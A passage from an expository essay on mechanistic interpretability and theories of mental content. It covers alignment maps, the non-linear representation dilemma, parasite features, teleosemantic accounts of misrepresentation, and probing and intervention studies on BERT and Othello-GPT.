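Swapping unit 1 reproduces the source's activation, and swapping unit 2 changes nothing, so the answer stays "yes" either way. To reach the last row, we have to convert the units into the variables, swap $B_1$, and convert back. $B_1$ is half the sum of the two units, and $B_2$ is half their difference.

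The function that does this conversion is the alignment map. It has to be reversible, and this one is linear because it uses only weighted sums. Researchers usually find a map through distributed alignment search. They train the map until swaps in the network produce the algorithm's answers, then measure its accuracy on new examples. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier applied this method to networks trained on the matching task. They found no good match between the variables and groups of units, but they found one after rotating the space of activations.

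### Any network fits any algorithm

How complicated may the map be? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if it can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved this for transformers with random starting weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes it plausible for trained ones.
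- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map. For the variable $B_1$ at one layer, it goes roughly like this:

1. Give every activation new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate identifies the input by itself. There are more real numbers than any list can hold, so this is always possible.
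2. Assign one coordinate to $B_1$. Since it identifies the input, a lookup table can turn it into "same" or "different".
3. Swap that coordinate between two runs. If the result is a combination that no ordinary input produces, we can choose which unused activation the map converts it back to.
4. Choose an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. Small changes to it don't alter the answer, so there is a whole region to choose from and we never run out.

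The map therefore contains the right answer for every possible swap. The later layers must be able to produce each answer, but they don't need to compare $B_1$ with anything.

Probing has the same problem, since an unlimited probe can read any property of a text from activations that identify the text. An unlimited alignment map can do this too, and it can also turn a swapped state into whatever activation gives the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, also make this comparison with probing.

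### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

The first experiment used the matching task and a network with three layers of 16 units. Linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at the first two, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network stores the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three layers. The most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even when the network had random weights.

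In the second, language-based task, a model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, then should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could match models of every size to the algorithm with 100 percent accuracy when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a non-linear map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step tested, including before training.

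These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. As training went on, maps with just one or two layers became sufficient, but linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues did not always find a map that worked on new inputs. For the matching task, they also tried an algorithm whose variable is an exact copy of the first object, and accuracy on new inputs stayed near 50 percent even with non-linear maps. A map trained on only 1,000 examples exceeded 99 percent accuracy on those examples, so it could memorize the answers. In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues point to the difficulty of learning such maps, but that difficulty affected this algorithm far more than the others.

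### The case for linear maps

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' best evidence for this limit comes from a task in which they knew which algorithm the network used. The network saw three pairs of objects and had to calculate "(pair 1 matches and pair 2 matches) or (pair 2 matches and pair 3 matches)". Calculating "pair 2 matches and (pair 1 matches or pair 3 matches)" gives the same answer through different intermediate steps.

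They trained one network to use each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. At the layer where they had placed the variables, linear maps gave these results:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Accuracy for that algorithm (%) | Accuracy for the other algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "And", then "or" of the results | about 100 | about 75 |
| "Or", then "and" of the results | about 100 | about 65 |

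Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly, so their fit didn't show which one the network used. But training had put each variable in its own fixed set of units, which made the variables easy to find with a linear map. They may be harder to find this way in a network that develops its own encoding.

Some networks clearly store variables in ways that linear maps can't separate. Csordás, Geiger and others trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the list as the vector's length, with different positions layered like an onion.

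The evidence from large language models is less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues answer that a feature can need several dimensions and still occupy a part of the space that a linear map can isolate. They knew of no non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model that interventions had shown to matter. So restricting the map to linear functions is a reasonable bet for these models, but a failed linear match doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent.

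### Parasite features

A successful linear match can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a false grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a linear map can make a model appear to follow it.

Suppose an activation contains a number $g$, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a number $n$, which controls the verb. If $n$ is negative the model writes "is", and if it is positive the model writes "are". Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is −1 for both, and the model ignores $g$ when it chooses the verb. Now use a map with the coordinates $u = g$ and $v = n - g$:

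| Case | u | v | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| "Woman" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | is |
| "Man" with u from "woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |
| "Woman" with u from "man" | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the silly rule predicts, but gender affects the verb only because the map ties $n$ to $g$ when it converts the coordinates back. Sutter and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

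A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates revealed the grammatical parasite in a real model, Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The same thing happened with a rule that someone might seriously propose. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might record that the units column carries a one. If it does, replacing that record with the record from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. A map of the same kind produced such changes. But removing the two dimensions the map used only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model might have compensated. But a map could also connect the carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

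The geometry provides a useful check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb. In the two parasitic cases, the corresponding directions were perpendicular. Parasitic cases don't have to be perpendicular, though, so passing this check doesn't prove that a feature is real.

### Simplicity and new inputs

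Another proposal is to allow any map but count its complexity against it. This accounts for the training results, because a random network needs a more complicated map than a trained one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a more general reason to value simplicity. They think explaining a network means compressing its behavior in a way that helps people understand how it generalizes. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

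Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. They were inclined to trust linear maps because those maps followed the model's own progress more closely, but they admitted that they couldn't support this intuition with an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may learn part of the task themselves.

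Geiger and colleagues put more weight on new inputs. A child who really compares two relations should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, where a lookup table of old examples would not help. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the 410-million-parameter model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The random network no longer matched, but the trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

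Testing the map on new inputs is a good way to catch memorized answers, and it makes the explanation useful for predicting what a model will do next. However, the new inputs have to differ in the right way, since the 80 percent result on random networks and the results for parasite features also came from inputs outside the training set. A map could also fail on new names because it was badly trained, even if the model does use the algorithm.

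These limits rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map even when the network and the algorithm are fixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has one ideal explanation, whose steps match the network's own. If they are right, swaps alone can't identify it, because several explanations can pass the same test.

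### Content from a role in an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues propose that once we have settled on a map and an algorithm, a state can inherit its content from the variable it corresponds to. In the matching task, $B_2$ compares two inputs that represent facial expressions, and the answer depends on the result. So $B_2$ means "these two faces have the same expression", and so does the part of the network that corresponds to it.

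This satisfies the three criteria proposed by Harding, a co-author of the paper. The state carries information about whether the faces match, and the network uses that information. The state can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling but something puts the network in the state for "different", the network will give the wrong answer, and the state's content explains the error.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Their example is a circuit that calculates $B_1$ and the final answer directly, without a separate step for the faces. We can still recover $B_2$ by checking whether the other two values agree, and we can control it with complicated enough interventions. But it would be odd to explain the circuit's success as a comparison of the faces,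 and we shouldn't expect the circuit to work when arrows replace the faces.

A harder problem arises when the network itself makes a mistake. Suppose one pair of different faces always puts the network in the state for "same". The original algorithm now fits imperfectly, while an algorithm with the variable "same, or this particular pair" fits exactly and counts the state as correct. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues recognize that error is possible only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate algorithm. They suggest we might prefer it if it is simpler and predicts new cases better, or if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it.

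Whether the horse unit can be wrong depends on that preference. Suppose the network's output copies the unit, and we swap the unit's state between randomly chosen pictures. An algorithm whose variable is "horse" agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, failing only when the swapped-in state comes from a picture of a cow at night. An algorithm whose variable is "horse or cow at night" agrees every time. If we choose the more accurate algorithm, the unit is never wrong. If we choose the simpler one, the variable is "horse", and the unit is wrong about cows at night. But simplicity doesn't settle the choice in the farm example, where "animal in the barn" is about as simple as "horse" and also agrees every time.

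The proposal could still settle the matter if we knew what the output meant. Geiger and colleagues assume that inputs and outputs already have content and set aside the question of how they get it. Their account uses that content to interpret the states in between, so it can't explain where content originally comes from. In the farm example, the unit is wrong about a cow at night if the output guides the rider and right if it guides the farmer, but every swap gives the same result in both cases.

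## Function as the standard for correct and mistaken representation

Experiments on the network alone can't settle whether the horse unit misrepresents a cow when it activates for one at night, so proponents of teleosemantics appeal to the unit's function.

Biologists describe organs by their functions. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, so its stopping counts as a failure. On the most common account, the heart has this function because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and so natural selection preserved hearts.

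The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that this sense of function has to allow for malfunction. If a heart's function were only what the heart currently tends to do, a stopped heart would no longer have the function of pumping, so its failure to pump wouldn't be a malfunction. The standard is also purely descriptive. It follows from the heart's history and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Functions can also be lost. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that natural selection favored for flight, but a penguin that can't fly isn't malfunctioning.

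An internal state whose function involves horses can fail to perform that function when no horse is there. Teleosemantic theories disagree about what the function is.

### States with the function of indicating

In Dretske's 1981 theory, a signal carries only the information that its occurrence makes certain. In 1986 and 1988 he kept this strict relation, which he called indicating, and proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A state can't indicate a horse when no horse is there, but it can have the function of indicating a horse and fail to perform it.

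Dretske tested the idea with the example of bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is a natural case of misrepresentation only if the function of the internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Natural selection favored magnets that indicated both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

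Dretske first answered that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. If it can, there is no fixed list of nearer signs that its internal state could mean instead. Critics doubt that this works, and the requirement seems to rule out error in innate perception. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped learning as a general requirement, but he still thought that only learning could produce contents that explain behavior.

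Suppose an animal has an internal state that varies with whether a peanut is on its left or right. The animal learns through rewards to reach left or right according to that state. The state then controls the reaching *because* it correlated with the peanut's location, so the correlation helps explain how the animal later uses the state.

Training could give the horse unit control of a network's output in the same way. But if the training pictures included cows at night, the unit's firing never guaranteed that a horse was present, so it didn't strictly indicate a horse unless we hold daylight fixed.

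### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she first set out in 1984, doesn't require certainty. She treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer, which natural selection or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver senses danger, for example, it slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive for cover. To find the content of the splash, we work backwards from the beavers that respond:

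1. Identify what the consumer's response is for. Diving is for escaping danger.
2. Look at the past occasions on which responding this way helped beavers survive and reproduce.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to help. The answer is danger at that time and place, so that is what the splash means.

The splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough were accurate to make responding worthwhile.

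The standard test case is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's theory, the frog's prey-catching system is the consumer, and its function is to feed the frog. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when food was in front of them, so the visual state means "frog food here now". If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is mistaken.

On Karen Neander's theory, content depends instead on the system that produces the state, and a perceptual state represents what that system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favor a system only for sensitivities that earlier versions of it had, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. So the frog's perceptual state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet that fits this description has seen it correctly. Mistakes are still possible, since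 frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Neander also answers the problem of the causal chain. The frog's visual system responds both to an object and to the light it reflects. But natural selection favored responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. The state therefore represents the object rather than the light.

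Cohen uses the frog to raise a general objection. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings, all small, dark, moving things are flies and all frog food is flies. A state that tracked any one of these would have led the frog's ancestors to eat the same insects and survive at the same rate. We therefore can't use survival rates to determine whether the state has the function of tracking flies, food or small dark things. Millikan can reply that eating flies benefited frogs because flies are food, not because they are dark, while Neander can reply that the flies' darkness explains why frogs respond to them. Both explanations are correct, so the dispute is about which one determines what the state represents.

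Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that Millikan's choice is wrong. Creatures called kimu evolve a state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning it leads them uphill toward something red, such as the rising sun. The trait spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorfs this way". But if someone plants a red flag among the snorfs, the kimu will walk up to it, so Pietroski concludes that they must be representing red.

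The kimu's response to the flag shows that red triggers the state, which Millikan accepts. The dispute is over whether the kimu that walk toward the flag are seeing correctly or making a fatal mistake, and their response doesn't show which.

The two theories also differ on the content of the horse unit. If the rider is the consumer, Millikan's theory gives the unit the content "horse", so firing at a cow in the dark is an error. Neander's theory would more naturally give it the content "horse-shaped thing". If the cow presents that shape in the dark, the unit is correct, and any mistake happens later, when the network treats the shape as a horse.

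### Correlations that explain success

In a brain or a neural network, many states interact, and it is often unclear which part is the consumer. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does without one and starts from the task of the whole system. Achieving an outcome counts as a system's task if two conditions hold:

- The system achieves the outcome reliably, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
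- Past success explains why the system behaves this way, through natural selection, learning from feedback or an organism's own survival. Alternatively, someone designed the system to achieve the outcome.

A state carries correlational information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely given that state. Shea requires a single underlying reason for the correlation, so that it extends to new cases. Someone who has counted the rings of a few trees can work out the age of a tree with 42 rings, because the same process produces the rings in all of them. A state represents a condition if its correlation with the condition explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs its task.

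Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a workbench to a charger. One internal number, $r$, varies with the machine's position, and another, $t$, is set to the charger's location. The machine calculates $t - r$, the distance left to travel, and uses it to set its wheel speed. If the light gets dimmer along the bench, $r$ also varies with brightness. But brightness explains how the machine reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position. Position explains this without the added fact, so $r$ represents position. If noise changes $r$ and the machine stops in the wrong place, we can explain the failure by saying that $r$ misrepresented where the machine was.

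Shea also offers a practical check, which he admits is fallible, for identifying the correlation that determines what a state represents. The best candidate is the correlation whose strengthening would most improve the system's success and whose weakening would most reduce it.

Suppose developers trained the network to find horses, and its output copies the horse unit. The network is right about nine pictures in ten, and it would be right every time if the unit fired for horses and nothing else. The unit's link to "horse or cow at night" is already perfect, and weakening that link so that the unit did not fire for cows at night would improve the network. The check therefore favors "horse", and firing for a cow at night is an error. The unit may also be closely linked to a certain outline, but the outline explains the network's success only because it usually belongs to a horse.

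Now suppose developers trained a second network to find animals in the barn, using pictures from the farm, and it happened to end up with the same weights. In this network, firing at a cow by night is correct. The two networks differ only in what training rewarded. Every probability is the same in both, and so are the 0.61 bits about "horse" and the 0.97 bits about "horse or cow at night".

The first network can make this error without malfunctioning. If horses and cows look alike in the dark, and training penalizes a missed horse more than a false alarm, then training will favor a unit that fires at both. The network then performs as well as its pictures allow, but its unit still misrepresents the cow.

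For the frog, Shea rules out "small dark thing" for the same reason as the outline. But he thinks there is no fact about whether the state means "flying insect" or "flying nutritious object", because the frog does nothing that depends on the difference. He expects more definite contents in systems with more interacting parts. This position is reasonable, but it means some questions about what a simple unit represents have no answer.

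### Testing for a mistake by correcting it

Harding turns the idea of error into an experiment, which could show whether BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it took "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher would:

1. Choose an activation $h$ and write down the true label, which gives "noun" a probability of 1.
2. Train several successful probes for part of speech, choosing kinds of probe that might plausibly read the activation as the later layers do.
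3. Change the activation so that every one of these probes moves toward "noun".
4. Check that probes for other properties, such as the sentence's structure, give nearly the same answers as before.
5. Run the rest of BERT on the changed activation. If it now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

In symbols, the third step requires every probe $g_Z$ to satisfy

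$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z \,\|\, g_Z(a(h))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p_Z \,\|\, g_Z(h)\big)$$

where $p_Z$ is the true label and $a(h)$ is the changed activation. Suppose a probe first gives "noun" a probability of 0.2. Its distance from the true label is then $-\log_2 0.2$, or 2.32 bits. If the change raises the probability to 0.7, the distance falls to 0.51 bits, so this probe meets the condition.

This test shows whether BERT represents part of speech incorrectly, whereas removing the information about part of speech would show only whether BERT uses it. The test also distinguishes an incorrect representation from a missing one, because the researcher would have nothing to correct if BERT's activations carried no information about part of speech in any sentence.

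In practice, researchers can approximate the correction by calculating which small change to the activation would most reduce a probe's loss on the true label, then repeating this step many times. This method usually relies on a single probe, which may not use the activation as BERT does. Later layers may also compensate for a mistake, so that correcting it doesn't change the final output. Harding suggests using the model's own last step to convert each later layer's activation into a prediction.

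The test needs a true label and a measure of which outputs are better, and Harding takes both from a specified task. If we correct the horse unit by silencing it when the input is a cow at night, the output gets better for the rider and worse for the farmer. We can therefore use the experiment to find errors once we know the task, but not to work out what the task is.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

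In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to find a standard that depends neither on history nor on a goal an outsider assigns. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that causally contributes to the system's continued existence.

To measure how well a system persists, they use a viability function. Their main choice is the negative entropy of the system's state $X_\tau$ after some period of time $\tau$:

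$$V = -H(X_\tau)$$

Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If the entropy is high, the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, so they are very unlikely to be in one of those. A bacterium therefore needs low entropy to survive, though low entropy doesn't guarantee survival.

Next, they scramble the link between the system and its environment. If $p(x_0, y_0)$ is the probability of finding system state $x_0$ together with environment $y_0$ at the start, scrambling replaces it with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Each state remains as common as before, but the pairings are now random. The value of the information is the viability that this costs:

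$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Moving rocks at random between fields hardly changes their chance of crumbling to dust within a year, so information has almost no value for a rock. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but if we move it to another place with warm ocean and cool air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later, so its information also has little value. By contrast, if we move a bird that has hidden food for the winter to a random forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places and it is more likely to starve.

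Much of a system's information may be useless to it. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that removes the most information without changing the animal's viability. The information left after that scrambling is the semantic information, in this case 1 bit.

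They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. But it can eat food up to one step away, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle locations the food is in. Removing the distinction between those three reduces the information to 1.37 bits without harming the agent.

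The method gives each state a content as well as an amount of information. The content is the probability of each environment given that state, after useless information is removed. For example, when the agent's internal state is set to location 2, its content is that the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, each with a probability of one third.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation appears when information has negative value, as it would for a bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But negative value describes a harmful pattern over many cases and doesn't identify when an otherwise useful state is wrong in a particular case.

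### Replacing survival with a training loss

A trained network's weights stay in the same file whether or not its activations match the pictures it receives. The original measure, which is based on viability, would therefore give information about as little value for the network as for a rock. An obvious alternative is to use success at the training task instead of viability.

We can calculate the result for the two networks with the same horse unit, assuming that the output copies the unit:

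| | Trained to find horses | Trained to find animals in the barn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 100% |
| Correct answers after scrambling | 50% | 52% |
| Value of the information | 40 points | 48 points |
| Amount of semantic information | 0.61 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Content of firing | Horse (5/6) or cow (1/6) | Horse or cow at night (certain) |

The 0.61 bits in the first column come from ignoring the difference between day and night. The unit fires at one cow in five, always in the dark. If we let it fire at one cow in five regardless of the time of day, the network still gets 90 percent of its answers right, so the information about night is useless for finding horses. For finding animals in the barn, the same change would cause mistakes, so the full 0.97 bits count as useful.

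The task therefore changes both the amount and the content, even though the unit and the probabilities stay the same. But in the first network, the content of firing already includes a one-in-six chance of a cow, so a cow doesn't make that content false. Firing at a cow would be an error only if we rounded the content up to "horse", and the measure includes no rule for doing that.

The choice of training labels also determines which distinctions matter. If the output depends only on the unit, we can blur any differences between pictures with the same label without changing the average loss. The amount of semantic information therefore can't exceed the information the unit carries about the label.

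Using the training loss as the network's goal brings back the problem that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They object that if an outsider assigns the goal, the information has meaning for the outsider and not for the system. They acknowledge that a scientist also has to choose the viability function, but reply that it applies to any physical system and that almost any goal requires the system to keep existing. A training loss isn't universal in this way, but unlike a goal that someone assigns afterwards, it helped cause the network's present weights.

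### A duplicate without a history

In the best-known objection to teleosemantics, lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, called Swampman, would talk and act like the original. But he has no history of selection or learning, so his states have no functions, and teleosemantics implies that he has no thoughts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure avoids this result because it depends only on how a system and its environment behave from now on.

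Shea accepts the result for the simple, unconscious states that his theory covers, but argues that it holds only briefly. He imagines two monkeys formed by chance, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, nothing makes one monkey's reach correct and the other's mistaken. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes and learned from doing so, its past success helps explain why it still reaches that way, and missing a grape then counts as a failure.

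The two farm networks support this reply. Suppose a third network's random starting weights happen to match theirs exactly. It would then duplicate both the network that finds horses and the one that finds animals in the barn. If duplicates always shared their contents, its unit would have to be both wrong and right about a cow at night.

Unlike the monkey, this network might never learn anything. Shea's condition about survival applies only to organisms, so the unit would get a function only if someone trained the network further or put it to use. If Shea is right, a model's weights don't determine what its states mean, and a researcher who has the weights but knows nothing about the training may lack evidence that no experiment on the model could provide.

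### Who chooses the task?

Another objection is that these theories contain a hidden arbitrary choice. In a response to reviews of his book, Shea addresses the philosopher Frances Egan's charge that his account has a pragmatic element he hadn't recognized. If researchers choose the task to suit their interests, the content of a representation depends on those interests too.

Shea defends his view in the book by arguing that content depends on causal explanations. Whether a correlation helped a behavior survive or spread is a fact about the past that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. If causal explanation does depend on our interests, then so does every science. This answers the charge that we can choose any task we like, but a system's history may still support more than one task.

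Suppose that the people who labelled the training pictures also mistook cows at night for horses. The developers designed the network to find horses, but its training rewarded it for firing in response to those cows. The firing is then an error by the standard of the developers' design but correct by the standard of what training rewarded. Shea allows functions from different sources to conflict in this way. He mentions rats that learn to press a lever to stimulate the reward centers of their brains, which is a success by the standard of learning but not of evolution.

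Anyone who claims that the unit is wrong therefore has to specify which standard they are using. Appealing to the designers is often sensible, because people usually want to know whether a model does what its developers intended. But, as Shea acknowledges, design can't be the original source of content, because it depends on the designers' intentions.

History also can't distinguish between tasks that always had the same answer, as "animal in the barn" and "horse or cow at night" do on the farm. Shea can say "animal in the barn" is the better candidate, because arbitrary combinations rarely explain why something happened. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a view about which properties are natural.

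### What information still contributes

All these theories still rely on information, but none defines a state's content as whatever the state carries the most bits about. On Shea's theory, the horse unit can mean "horse" only because a horse is more likely to be present when the unit fires. Without that correlation, training would not have favored letting the unit control the output. Even Millikan, who puts more weight on how a state is used, relies on information to answer one objection. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, so it might seem that its state should mean "uninfected food". She replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infection, so its visual system can't have the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food.

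How much information a state needs depends on the task. A state only very weakly linked to predators may be enough to explain why an animal flees, because failing to flee can be fatal. Mann argues in *Consequences of a functional account of information* that function also determines which probabilities to use. They should come from the cases that shaped the user's response, which for a trained network would be its training data.

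According to Shea, neuroscientists follow a similar order in one method that uses brain scans. In a typical experiment, people choose between abstract images, and the chance that each image brings a reward keeps changing. The researchers first list algorithms that could produce the choices people make. Each algorithm has to calculate certain quantities along the way, such as the expected reward. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with those quantities from one choice to the next. The researchers know what the task is before they measure any correlations, and the correlations help them decide which algorithm the brain is using to perform it.

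## Applying the criteria to language models

The horse unit is invented, so its function can be stipulated. Real models are harder to judge. One of the most closely studied is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on records of the board game Othello. Their paper, *Emergent World Representations*, reports that the model represents the board, although it is never given one as input.

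In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color several times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which color is on each square.

Othello-GPT's only input is that list, such as "D3, E3". Its training data contained no colors or rules, and nothing to indicate that the squares form a grid. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Afterwards, its first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization doesn't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time.

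### What the moves already settle

The moves determine the board, so by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem the full activation carries all the information about the board. This is just as true before training, so it is not evidence of what Othello-GPT learned.

Mutual information also can't distinguish between two ways of labelling the board. Li and colleagues labelled each square "black", "white" or "empty". Later researchers used "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. They counted black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs on even-numbered ones. Each move adds one disc, so counting the discs on the board reveals whether the next move is odd or even. A complete board in one labelling therefore translates into the other without loss. The two labellings have the same entropy, and the activation carries the same number of bits about each.

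### Reading the board with a probe

The two labellings differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Li and colleagues first trained probes for black, white and empty. At the seventh layer, the probes got these shares of squares wrong:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2 | 1.7 |

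Training the model barely helped the linear probe, but it cut the nonlinear probe's error rate from 26.2 to 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model with different labels. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" got about 75 percent. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is. This is the xor calculation from the section on usable information, which a linear probe can't do.

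An accuracy of 75 percent is hardly better than a probe could achieve with no information about color. Over a full game, about 47 percent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of each disc at random would get about 73 percent right.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes a similar point with a better baseline. He trained decoders on a summary of the moves that records who placed each disc but ignores every later change of color. These decoders got 80 percent of squares right, more than the 74 percent he reports for the linear black-and-white probe. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", decoders using the same summary got 81 percent and the linear probe got 99 percent. By Garg's calculation, the probe closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the activations must reflect the changes of color.

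This comparison matters because some facts about the board are easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose that a network has learned a model of the world only if an equally simple reader couldn't get the same facts from the input. Disc colors pass this test, but whether a square is empty does not, because a square is occupied if it started with a disc or appears in the list of moves. The evidence for usable information is therefore strong only for disc colors, and only under the relative labelling.

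### Changing the board

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different color for one disc. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test but changed the activations just by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

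| Change | Errors if the model ignores the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most impressive because no legal game leads to those positions, so the model can't have learned its answers from examples of them. However, the changes had to cover several layers. After a change at a single layer, the next layer restored the original color, apparently from information that the change hadn't touched.

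Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. Directions from a probe for one game changed a model's moves in the other game nearly as well as directions from a probe for that second game.

This is much better evidence of use than most probing studies have, but it doesn't show that the board explains every move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, Othello-GPT often reaches the right set of legal moves before the layer where the probe can read the whole board correctly. Changing the model's representation of the board late in the game still worked (0.11 errors against 1.99), so the model probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

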